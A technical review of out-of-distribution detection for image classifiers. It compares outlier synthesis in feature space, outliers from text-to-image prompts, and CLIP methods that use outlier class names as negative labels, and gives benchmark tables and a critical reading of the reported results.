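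NPOS makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it does need compact classes. Tao and colleagues therefore train with a loss that pulls each image embedding towards a single vector for its class. Their main experiments fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet-100, with text embeddings of the class names as these vectors, and reach an FPR95 of 5.76%. Crossing the two sampling methods with the two classification losses gives:

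| Classification loss | VOS: FPR95 | NPOS: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.16 | 17.94 |
| Compact classes | 15.08 | 5.76 |

The more flexible sampling rule gains about one point with ordinary training and nine once the classes are compact. The k-NN score already achieves 17.91% when applied to the ordinary classifier with no outliers. When Tao and colleagues reduced the weight of the outlier loss to 0.01, performance moved back towards that of a classifier trained without outliers, so the outliers do contribute in the compact case.

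### The three methods on ImageNet-100

In the DREAM-OOD experiments, Du and colleagues compared all three methods on ImageNet-100. In the table below, the column for the other three sets averages FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

| Method | Average FPR95 / AUROC | FPR95 on Textures | FPR95 on the other three | Accuracy on known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, no outliers | 48.68 / 89.46 | 63.80 | 43.63 | 87.64 |
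| GAN | 85.42 / 66.98 | 91.00 | 83.57 | 79.52 |
| VOS | 49.02 / 90.03 | 66.10 | 43.33 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 44.00 / 89.04 | 8.98 | 55.68 | 85.37 |

The GAN makes results much worse, and VOS barely changes them. NPOS has a lower average FPR95 than the energy score only because it detects nearly all of the Textures images. It does worse on each of the other three sets and lowers accuracy by two points. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that methods with compact features generally have an advantage on Textures, because its images lie far from natural photographs in feature space. The compact classes may therefore explain more of NPOS's result than the outliers do.

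NPOS's FPR95 of 44.00% is also a long way from the 5.76% that Tao and colleagues report for the same kind of test. The starting network accounts for much of the gap: with fine-tuned CLIP, the energy score alone has an FPR95 of 19.27%. Ye and colleagues provide another comparison on ImageNet-100, using a ResNet-50:

| FPR95 on ImageNet-100 | Tao and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | DREAM-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
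| Energy, no outliers | 19.27 | 59.85 | 48.68 |
| Best post hoc score tested | 17.91 | 34.75 | 41.17 |
| VOS | 19.16 | 57.85 | 49.02 |
| NPOS | 5.76 | 36.13 | 44.00 |

VOS stays within two points of the energy score in all three comparisons. NPOS improves on the energy score each time, but it beats the best post hoc score only with CLIP, in experiments run by its own designers. On CIFAR-100, Ye and colleagues found that VOS was clearly harmful, raising FPR95 to 80.5% from the energy score's 69.4%, while NPOS lowered it to 45.8%.

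### Geometrically constrained synthesis

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), published in March 2026, chooses an outlier's direction separately from its distance. It applies principal component analysis to the features of each class to find the directions in which they vary most and least, then excludes the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance. An outlier starts at the class mean and moves along one of the remaining directions. Real features hardly vary in these directions, so even a short step leads away from the data.

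GCOS chooses the step length with a heuristic borrowed from conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how strange a new example is by ranking its score among the scores of held-out examples. GCOS computes Mahalanobis scores for held-out images of the class and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. It then searches for the two step lengths at which the outlier would have those scores and picks a random length between them. The aim is to make the outlier stranger than nearly all real examples, but not absurdly so.

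For the nine embeddings above, the vertical direction has almost no variance. If the held-out features followed the fitted Gaussian, GCOS would place its outliers between 1.15 and 1.43 above or below the origin, closer than VOS, which places them at 2.0. With more dimensions, the outliers look less natural. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction, and GCOS has to reach the same total by moving in only one. In a 128-dimensional Gaussian, this requires a step of more than 12 standard deviations in a direction where real features rarely exceed 3.

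Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on false alarms if the new ID examples and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. During GCOS training the held-out images influence the outliers, which influence the network, so the guarantee does not apply. The loss pushes the energy of the outliers above that of real features by a margin. (The formula as printed omits the energy's minus sign, and would do the opposite if taken literally.)

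The main evaluation uses near-OOD inputs: familiar digits in new colours (Colored MNIST), unknown dog breeds, defective versions of industrial parts (MVTec), and retinal photographs showing other diseases. The AUROC figures are:

| Data | No outliers | VOS | DREAM-OOD | GCOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 85.60 | 94.71 | 96.00 | 99.50 |
| Dog breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 79.00 | 99.55 |
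| MVTec | 94.86 | 80.37 | 94.69 | 95.61 |
| Retinal photographs | 69.74 | 70.52 | 73.35 | 79.23 |
| Average | 84.64 | 86.21 | 85.76 | 93.47 |

NCIS, a later method that generates images, comes closest to GCOS, with an average of 91.97%, and is slightly better on MVTec. GCOS is the more consistent of the two feature-space methods, since VOS makes detection of defective parts much worse. GCOS's retinal result is still poor, because it accepts 73% of the unfamiliar diseases at the usual threshold.

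Some of these comparisons need caution. The FPR95 figures for dogs are 80%, 5%, 80% and 0% in the order of the table. All are multiples of 5%, as they would be if the test used only 20 images of unknown breeds. In that case, GCOS beats VOS by a single image. The post hoc baselines also look odd, because the largest logit normally behaves much like the energy score, but their AUROCs on dogs are 58.4% and 88.4% respectively. This suggests that the two results came from different networks or test samples.

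The paper also tries proper conformal testing after training, with a fresh held-out set. An image's p-value for a class is

$$p_k = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{held-out scores at least as high}\}}{1 + n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of held-out images of class $k$, and the test flags the image if even its largest p-value is below the chosen level. On dogs, two of the three versions have an AUROC of exactly 50%, and the paper blames the small held-out sets. The arithmetic supports this. The experiment holds out about a tenth of the Colored MNIST images. The same share of the dog photographs would leave about 14 per breed, and then no p-value could be lower than 1/15, or 6.7%. A test at the 5% level would never flag anything.

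### Sampling between the classes

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts in the space between classes, which GCOS avoids. Its method, HamOS, places embeddings on a sphere and takes the midpoint between the means of two neighbouring classes. From there, it simulates a particle that moves over the sphere with random momentum and tends to drift towards places with a larger average k-NN distance from both classes. Each stop becomes an outlier unless the estimated density of ID data there is much higher than at the starting point. A single run therefore supplies some outliers near the classes and others farther away.

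HamOS aims to generate more varied outliers than VOS and NPOS, which sample only in narrow regions. Compared with other methods trained only on ID data, it reportedly improves FPR95 by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 but only 5.96% on CIFAR-100. It assumes that the space between two class means is mostly empty, and uses a density check for cases where it isn't.

*VMF-GOS* (2026) is closer to VOS. It replaces the Gaussian with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the Gaussian's counterpart on a sphere, and samples from a ring of low likelihood around each class. It is designed for data in which some classes have far fewer examples than others, and it balances outlier synthesis to account for this.

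### What a feature vector leaves out

Generating feature vectors takes little compute. Tao and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100 in 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 minutes with VOS, and neither method needs an image generator. Sampling the vectors also requires no text. NPOS uses class names when fine-tuning CLIP, but it uses the average embedding of each class when training a network from scratch.

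On the other hand, people can't check outlier vectors by looking at them, as they can when they remove a generated cat from the outliers for a cat classifier. A vector also may not correspond to any possible image. This was one reason DREAM-OOD decoded its sampled embeddings into images.

The outliers also can't train the earlier layers of the network. They enter at the output layer, so their part of the loss can adjust only that layer and the small network that separates outliers from ID data. The earlier layers learn only from the losses on real images. This is a limitation when the features don't distinguish outliers from ID data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues in which dogs overlapped with cats in feature space, an outlier placed where the dogs were would also have been placed on the cats. To separate them, the earlier layers would have to learn new features, which they can do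 only from actual images. Du and colleagues tried generating VOS outliers at intermediate layers, which exposes more of the network to them, but the results were best at the penultimate layer, where the classes are most distinct.

Ye and colleagues get around this by taking their outlier features from real training images. Before averaging, a convolutional network has a grid of feature vectors, each corresponding roughly to one part of the image. They apply the output layer to each vector and treat it as background if the correct class gets a probability below 1% (10% on CIFAR-10). Training then shortens these background vectors, which generally weakens their logits. Because the vectors come from real images, training can also adjust the earlier layers. With the energy score, this cut FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 59.9% to 33.4%. The method helps most when unfamiliar images resemble the backgrounds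 of familiar ones, as the scenes in SUN and Places do. It helps less with new objects that look like known ones, because the backgrounds contain no examples of them.

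## Asking an image generator for outliers in words

The simplest way to get outliers as images rather than feature vectors is to prompt a text-to-image generator. For a dog-breed classifier, one might ask for a wolf, a fox, or "an animal that is not a dog". Du and colleagues rejected this approach when they designed DREAM-OOD.

### The argument against prompts

DREAM-OOD is based on three premises: there are exponentially many possible outliers, the informative ones lie at the boundary of the in-distribution data, and people can hardly put into words a thing whose appearance they don't know. It therefore samples embeddings near the edge of the training data and gives those to the generator in place of a class name.

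The argument could support any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| No prompt describes the useful outliers | A list of prompts that works as well as sampled embeddings |
| Such prompts exist, but nobody can find them | A search that finds them |
| The generator doesn't follow them | Accurate images from prompts for unusual things |
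| Prompts give too little variety | A prompted set as varied as a sampled one |

Du and colleagues mostly write as if the problem were finding the prompts. They say one cannot "easily" describe the outliers or "trivially" generate prompts for them, which leaves open the possibility of doing so with effort.

The third premise overlooks that an outlier unknown to the classifier may be familiar to the person writing the prompt. Wolves are outliers for a classifier of dog breeds, but most people can describe a wolf. People can also describe things nobody has seen, such as a hen with hooves. The premise is much stronger when the unknown class is new to everyone, such as a defect that no factory has produced yet. It may also hold for images that differ from the training data in ways that have no name.

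### Counting the prompts

Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It accepts about 75 of them, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. Choosing one token takes $\log_2 49{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so a full prompt can carry

$$75 \times 15.6 \approx 1{,}170 \text{ bits},$$

which corresponds to about $10^{352}$ different prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish. But if only one in $10^{300}$ made sense, $10^{52}$ would remain.

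A prompt can't specify every pixel, since even a compressed photograph takes up hundreds of thousands of bits, but outlier training doesn't need that precision. Du and colleagues trained with 100,000 generated images, and a unique label for each would take 17 bits, or two tokens. DREAM-OOD, which uses embeddings, also samples only a tiny fraction of the possible outliers, so their number is no reason to prefer embeddings to prompts.

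One prompt can produce many images because the generator starts from fresh random noise each time, but the images may all look rather alike. Du and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they generated extra training images for the known classes. With 1,000 images per class, the fixed prompt "A high-quality photo of a" plus the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.28% to 87.74%, while sampled embeddings raised it to 88.46%. Each sampled embedding starts from a particular training photograph, so the embeddings probably capture variation in pose and setting that the fixed prompt leaves out. Comparing them with a set of prompts that varied the pose and setting would have been a harder test.

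### Words and the classifier's boundary

A more serious problem is that a prompt contains no information about the classifier. Suppose two classifiers learn the class "hen", one from photographs of ordinary brown hens and the other from photographs of many ornamental breeds. Guinea fowl may lie far outside the first classifier's training data and very close to the second's. Even an expert on birds couldn't tell from the prompt "a photo of a guinea fowl" which classifier would learn more from the resulting images, because that depends on the training photographs and the features each network learned from them.

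However, one can check where the images fall after generating them. For example, one could prompt for two hundred species of bird, generate a few images of each, and measure their k-NN distance from the training embeddings. The species whose images fall just beyond the training data would then supply the outliers. This is outlier mining, as in POEM, with a generator in place of a fixed collection. It discards some images but doesn't require anyone to describe the boundary.

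*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the work between a prompt and a classifier. It prompts Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the name of a known class, so that generation starts near that class. Gradients from the classifier then push the image away from the training data, towards the boundary. The method uses a prompt because images generated without one can end up too far from the training data to be useful.

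### Outliers from 900 class names

Du and colleagues did test prompts directly, using the names of the 900 ImageNet-1K classes outside ImageNet-100 to generate outliers. They made as many images as for DREAM-OOD, which works out at about 111 per name. Du gives both FPR95 and AUROC for this test:

| Outliers | ImageNet-100: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (energy score) | 48.68 / 89.46 | 80.19 / 77.07 |
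| Images from other class names | 43.55 / 87.84 | 49.89 / 85.87 |
| DREAM-OOD | 38.76 / 92.02 | 40.31 / 90.15 |

DREAM-OOD is clearly better than class names alone on both test beds. But class names alone achieve about half of its reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-100 and about three quarters on CIFAR-100. They also do about as well as NPOS, which has an FPR95 of 44.00% and 46.68% respectively, even though NPOS is designed to place outliers at the edge of the training data and class-name prompts are not.

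On ImageNet-100, the class names improve FPR95 but make AUROC worse than with no outliers. This can happen because FPR95 depends on a single threshold. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Three of the OOD images look more anomalous than every ID image, and the other two each look more anomalous than 18 ID images, just short of the threshold. FPR95 is 40% and AUROC is 96%. If training pushes one of those two past all the ID images but makes the other look more ordinary than any of them, FPR95 falls to 20% and AUROC falls to 80%. The prompted outliers may similarly have helped on most unfamiliar images and hurt badly on a few.

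The CIFAR-100 result may understate how well class names work. Du and colleagues describe only the one list of 900 names, and CIFAR-100 shares classes such as lions, tigers and oranges with ImageNet-1K. If they used the same list for both test beds, some of the CIFAR-100 outliers probably showed known classes.

The test lacks three obvious improvements: names chosen for their closeness to the known classes, detailed descriptions in the prompts, and a newer generator than Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. ImageNet-100 is a random selection, so the other 900 classes include some near relatives of its animals along with many unrelated objects. For hens, a deliberate list might have included partridges, quails and guinea fowl. Du and colleagues tuned some of the other alternatives to DREAM-OOD, trying ten noise levels for one of them, but they report only one list of names.

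The test inputs may also not show the value of near outliers, because they are plants, scenes and textures, and few of them resemble hens or jellyfish. Training on bird images generated from prompts might help a classifier handle unfamiliar birds without improving any number in the table.

The experiment therefore shows only that one unselected list, used with one early generator, did worse than sampled embeddings, not that better prompts would fail. Later comparisons haven't necessarily tested prompts further. Gao and colleagues' main ImageNet-100 comparison, from 2025, repeats the DREAM-OOD result but has no entry for class-name prompts. Newer generators' performance would depend partly on how closely they follow prompts, which several benchmarks from 2026 measure.

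### Asking for "not a dog"

The most literal way to ask for an outlier is to negate the known classes, but image generators handle negation badly. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared images from pairs of prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Three vision models scored how clearly the lamp appeared in each image, and the benchmark subtracts the score for the "without" image from the score for the "with" image. A generator that always followed the negation would score 1. Three openly available generators scored at most 0.038, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached about 0.09.

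The vision models exaggerate the failure somewhat, since one of them, CLIP, gives nearly the same score whether or not the object is there. Human judgments are more convincing. Annotators saw the excluded object, attribute or relation in 87.3% of the images that two of the open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, made from negated prompts.

The wording of the negation made some difference. The open generators did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used words such as "no" and "not". FLUX.2 drew an ambulance when the prompt said there was not one on the road, but left out a tiger when the prompt said it was "absent" from a jungle clearing.

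*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on prompts that exclude an attribute but keep the object, such as "a non-red cup". Accuracy was 85.0% when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3% when it excluded one. A generator that ignored the colour word and picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would avoid red nine times out of ten. Allowing for images that fail for other reasons, such as a missing cup, it should pass about three quarters of the time. The much lower result suggests that mentioning red makes a red cup more likely.

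Ignoring negation is especially harmful in outlier training. The prompt "an animal that is not a dog" would produce many dogs, and the classifier would then learn to reject dogs. A better text encoder may not fix this. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to recognise negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, although the two runs also differed in how strongly the prompt guided the image.

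Negation is a poor way to ask for outliers even when it works. "Not a dog" covers forklifts as well as foxes, so it doesn't specify images near the edge of the data. Asking for a fox avoids this problem. Many diffusion models also accept a separate negative prompt, which steers the image away from whatever it names, so the main prompt doesn't need the word "not".

### Known objects with unfamiliar features

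Some near outliers are easiest to describe as a known object with something changed. The generator then has to apply an unusual attribute to the right object, an ability called attribute binding. *SANEval* (2026) measures it for colour, shape and texture, with higher scores meaning better binding. These are the results for GPT Image 1:

| Attribute | One object | Two objects | More than ten objects |
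| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Texture | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Shape | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

An outlier prompt usually needs only one object, so the steep decline on the right matters less than the low starting point for shape. Shape often separates one kind of animal or tool from another, and this generator binds it less reliably than any other attribute.

Image generators also follow long descriptions less accurately. Among the generators that Elfatairy and colleagues tested, the highest share of entirely correct images was 76.3% for prompts with a single positive statement and 8.4% for prompts with two positive and two negated statements. A detailed description of an outlier may therefore produce an image that matches only part of it.

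Familiar objects are especially hard to alter. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro, when prompted for a pentagon-shaped Moon, drew an arbitrary pentagonal figure in place of the Moon. When prompted for the Pyramids of Giza with a paisley pattern, it spread the paisley over the whole picture.

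*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested image generators on prompts that contradict common sense, such as one for a football team celebrating its defeat. Nano Banana Pro satisfied every requirement in 27.8% of these tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 in 23.0%, and the open FLUX.2 dev in 3.6%. Hu and colleagues deliberately collected very hard prompts, so these figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary ones. On GenEval, an older test of simple objects, colours, counts and positions, the best score has risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. "A photo of a partridge" is much closer to an ordinary prompt than to the football one.

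An image that departs from its prompt may still be a good outlier. A classifier could learn to reject the pentagonal figure because it differs from an ordinary photograph of the Moon, even though it isn't a pentagonal Moon. Harm arises when a prompt for a hen with hooves produces a normal hen, which is then used as an outlier in training.

A person or a separate model has to distinguish such images from real outliers. Discarding every image that the classifier confidently labels a hen could also remove real outliers that it hasn't learned to reject, which are the images it most needs to train on.

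### Better wordings for the same picture

An image generator that fails on one prompt may still make the right picture when the prompt is reworded. Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 while keeping the original requirements. The share of tasks in which the image met every requirement rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, with no change to the generator. For the prompts that contradict common sense, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

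Not every rewriter achieved this. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to rewrite prompts, reached only 15.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting lowered the result for spatial tasks from 18.4% to 12.5%. The largest gain, from 6.5% to 55.8%, came on tasks with a hidden calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can do the arithmetic first and put the answer in the prompt, so part of the improvement has little to do with describing an appearance better.

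The same approach could turn "something like a hen, but not a hen" into a list of specific birds with their plumage and posture. But in GenOlympiad, the rewriter had information about what the finished picture had to contain. For an outlier near the boundary, someone would first have to test the generated images on the classifier and pass the results back to the rewriter, which could then try other birds.

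### Textual inversion

Words do sometimes fail where the generator could have succeeded. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues demonstrated this with textual inversion, a way of teaching a generator a particular object from a few photographs, usually three to five. The method adds one made-up word to the prompt and learns a vector $v$ for it. The generator and the text encoder stay fixed. Training adds noise to the photographs and adjusts $v$ until the generator predicts that noise as well as possible:

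$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is a photograph with noise of level $t$ added, $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt containing the made-up word, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. Afterwards, the made-up word works in new prompts, such as requests for a painting of that object or a photograph of it on a beach.

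The learned vector can reproduce details of a hand-made toy, for example, that a written description misses. The generator could therefore already draw the toy, but the description didn't specify it well enough. The vocabulary has only 49,000 fixed vectors, one per token, whereas the learned vector can take any value. This result is the best support for DREAM-OOD's decision to work with vectors. It doesn't prove that no prompt would work, since an optimiser that follows gradients has a large advantage over a person trying out phrases.

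Textual inversion also needs photographs of what it reproduces. It cannot learn a vector for an outlier class that nobody has photographed, so it has the same problem as a written description. However, photographs of the known classes are available, and an embedding sampled near theirs can serve as the generator's input without a word for the outlier or an example of it.

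## Outlier names used in place of outlier images

An image generator normally has to turn a written description into an image before it can serve as an outlier, and the generator may leave out part of the description. CLIP removes the need for outlier images because it places images and texts in one space, so a detector can compare a photograph with the name of an outlier class as easily as with the name of a known class. For example, if the photograph matches "guinea fowl" better than "hen" or any other known class, the detector flags it.

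Most of these methods are zero-shot, meaning they use CLIP as it is and don't train on images of the known classes. They use the outlier names as reference points at test time, not as training examples.

### Names from someone who knows the outliers

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the names of both the known classes and the outlier classes. They applied a softmax to an image's similarities to all the names and summed the probabilities of the known classes. A low sum marks the image as out-of-distribution.

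| Known classes | OOD inputs | AUROC, class names only | AUROC with outlier names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90 | 99.95 |

For the house numbers in SVHN, the only outlier name was "number". The first row is a hard near-OOD test, on which the researchers scored about 96% by eye.

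They also ran the same test with a few outlier images. An image network that they had not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 93.25% with three images per outlier class and 95.73% with ten. By this measure, a name is about as useful as three to ten images, although the experiments with names and with images used different networks. A network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 98.70% with one image per class.

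These names are the exact outlier classes in the test, so the results show how well names work when someone already knows which outliers will appear. That is realistic if a user knows the likely outliers but has no images of them. Otherwise, the names have to come from another source.

### NegLabel: thousands of unrelated words

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, took the names from WordNet, a large database of English words. Their method, NegLabel, calls them negative labels. For an image embedding $h$, $K$ class names with embeddings $e_i$ and $M$ negative labels with embeddings $\tilde e_j$, the score is

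$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \tilde e_j)/\tau}}$$

A high score means that the image looks ID. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity.

Suppose the known classes are "hen" and "jellyfish", the negative labels are "guinea fowl" and "mountain", and the image shows a guinea fowl. Its similarities to the four names are 0.27, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12. Dividing by the temperature, 0.01, gives exponents of 27, 10, 30 and 12. The second and fourth terms are negligible, so the score is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{30})$, or 4.7%. An image of a hen with the "hen" and "guinea fowl" similarities swapped would score 95.3%. Without the temperature, the two scores would be 49.4% and 50.2%.

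NegLabel would normally exclude a name as close to a class name as "guinea fowl" is to "hen". It ranks WordNet's nouns and adjectives by their distance from the class names and keeps the 10,000 farthest. It leaves out the nearest 5% of the class names when measuring that distance, so with a thousand classes a word can be very close to a few of them and still qualify.

Distant names can work because there are so many of them. If "guinea fowl" were missing from the example, 10,000 names with a similarity of only 0.18 would together slightly outweigh "hen" at 0.27. In practice, NegLabel splits the names into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores. This limits the damage when a negative label happens to fit an ID image, but one perfect match for an OOD image also lowers the average by only about one percentage point. The method therefore works best when many names fit an OOD image to some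 degree.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to justify using many names as negative labels. If each name matches an ID image with a probability of 1% and an OOD image with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, then with 1,000 names an ID image gets about 10 matches and an OOD image about 20. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 14% of OOD images. With 10,000 names, the counts are about 100 and 200, and a threshold set the same way accepts almost no OOD images. Matches with real names aren't independent, since many names are near-synonyms, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement can't continue indefinitely.

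Their results on ImageNet-1K confirm this. They compare against MCM, an earlier method without negative labels that uses the largest softmax probability over the class names.

| Negative labels | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 43.93 |
| 10,000 random words | 34.69 |
| 1,000 farthest words | 36.14 |
| 10,000 farthest words | 25.40 |
| 20,000 farthest words | 26.56 |
| 50,000 farthest words | 31.67 |

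Using random words as negative labels gives half of the improvement, and choosing words distant from the known classes gives the rest. This is compatible with the case for near outliers in training, where the classifier learns its boundary from the outliers. A negative label matches any image that resembles it, so a name close to a known class would also match images of that class.

NegLabel also did better than methods that generate outliers as feature vectors. In the same comparison, CLIP fine-tuned with NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.93%, and CLIP fine-tuned with VOS had 41.32%. NegLabel's lowest FPR95 was 1.91% on iNaturalist, compared with 43.56% on Textures. WordNet includes many plant names and the iNaturalist images show plants, so some of the negative labels may name the test classes.

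### EOE: asking a language model for look-alikes

A language model can propose outlier names that suit the known classes. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) introduced EOE, a method that does this using GPT-3.5 and three prompts. For far-OOD inputs, the model groups the known classes into broad categories and lists things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them. For near-OOD inputs, it names three look-alikes for each class. When the unknown classes are of the same kind as the known ones, such as other bird species, it lists members of that kind that are missing from the data. Users therefore have to know roughly what kind of unknown to expect in order to choose a prompt.

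The score is the largest softmax probability among the class names minus a quarter of the largest among the outlier names. On ImageNet-1K, using 500 outlier names reduced FPR95 from MCM's 42.77% to 30.09%. FPR95 fell substantially on iNaturalist (from 30.92% to 12.29%), SUN and Places, but barely changed on Textures (from 57.85% to 57.53%).

The list helps to explain this pattern. Cao and colleagues print 300 of the names for ImageNet-1K, beginning with "Sunflower", "Waterfall" and "Desert". Nearly all are landscapes, weather, plants or views of the sky, and many appear more than once. ImageNet-1K consists mostly of animals and objects, so "Galaxy" and "Milky Way galaxy cluster" are far from its boundary. A few names, such as "Hot air balloon", "Underwater coral reef" and "Volcanic eruption", have the opposite problem, because balloons, coral reefs and volcanoes are ImageNet-1K classes.

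The names resemble the test inputs, which are plants and scenes in three of the four test sets. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its worked example gives "black stone", "mountain", "Ginkgo Tree", "river" and "Rapeseed" as the answer to a list of a husky, a cat, churches and a truck. The ImageNet-1K result is therefore weak evidence on whether a language model can find names near the boundary.

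A better test is how much the request for look-alikes contributes. Cao and colleagues compared three versions of the near-OOD prompt. For "horse", the version asking for look-alikes produced zebra, giraffe and deer, and the version asking for things that look different produced pineapple, laptop and mountain. These are the average FPR95 figures over three harder tests (ImageNet-1K against Textures, ImageNet-1K against a near-OOD set called NINCO, and known against unknown foods):

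| Outlier names | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 60.21 |
| Unrelated, with no condition on appearance | 60.64 |
| Visually different | 57.98 |
| Visually similar | 56.37 |
| Visually similar, from GPT-4 | 54.24 |

Unrelated names were no better than none. Look-alikes helped, but only by about four points, and a stronger language model added two more.

An outlier name can help detect an unknown class without describing it correctly. When ten ImageNet classes were the known ones, GPT-3.5 generated the outlier name "submarine". CLIP scored photographs of steam locomotives as closer to this name than to any other, which was enough to flag them as outliers.

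*NegAS* (2026) applies the same idea to object detection. A language model proposes names, and the method keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the class names. Taken literally, this rule scores a name by the class it resembles least. If the known classes are "hen" and "truck", it could keep "rooster" because a rooster is so unlike a truck. NegLabel's rule comes closer to measuring whether a name is far from all the classes.

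### OLE: condensing the names into prototypes

Lists of outlier names contain synonyms of known classes and many names that mean nearly the same thing. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding and Pang, 2024) therefore reduces a list of 11,508 nouns to 50 representative vectors. Its method, OLE, fits a mixture of 500 Gaussians to the nouns' embeddings, takes the centre of each Gaussian as a prototype, and keeps the 50 prototypes farthest from the known classes.

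OLE then adds 150 harder prototypes close to those classes. It picks class names at the fringe of the known classes and mixes the embedding $e$ of each with its nearest prototype $o$:

$$\tilde o = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha e, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 0.5$$

The result lies between an outlier name and a class name, always nearer the outlier. It generally doesn't correspond to any word.

Ding and Pang added these prototypes to CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder trained to recognise what an image does not contain. On ImageNet-1K the steps had these effects:

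| Outlier text | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| None (CLIPN alone) | 31.10 |
| All the nouns | 35.60 |
| 500 prototypes | 31.45 |
| The 50 farthest prototypes | 26.51 |
| The 50 farthest and 150 mixed prototypes | 24.12 |

Adding all the nouns made CLIPN worse, whereas random words improved on MCM in the NegLabel experiments. Both methods ended up at about 35%, but CLIPN started from a better result than MCM, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

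Unlike the WordNet names, these nouns can't have produced better results by naming the test classes, because Ding and Pang removed every noun that overlapped with the labels of the OOD sets. OLE also helped on near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as OOD, FPR95 fell from 21.92% to 16.94%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, it fell only from 54.30% to 52.55%.

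*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that rules of thumb for choosing negative labels do not accurately capture how words relate in meaning. Its method corrects for the bias that unreliable negatives introduce, and it reports state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. SynOOD edits real images and also tunes the negative labels' embeddings.

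### HFTT: training on text and testing on images

Text can also supply the training data for an image detector. Lee, Mok and colleagues (2024) do this in *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* with a method called HFTT. It inserts about 370,000 English words into prompts such as "This is a photo of a [word]" and encodes them with CLIP. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts only ten vectors, which take the place of negative labels. It finishes in under two minutes on one graphics processor.

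The probability $p(x)$ that a text or image is an outlier is one minus the NegLabel score, computed with the ten vectors. The loss is

$$\sum_{x \in \text{ID texts}} -\log\left(1-p(x)\right) + \sum_{x \in \text{all words}} -\beta(x)\log p(x), \qquad \beta(x) \propto 1-p(x)$$

The ID texts are prompts containing class names. The second sum treats every word as an outlier, including words that name known classes, so nobody has to filter them out first. Removing words with the same meaning as an ImageNet class made almost no difference.

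The weight $\beta$ concentrates training on words that still look ID. A word with an outlier probability of 20% counts eight times as much as one with 90%. This textual version of favouring near outliers lowered average FPR95 only slightly, from 41.18% to 40.69%.

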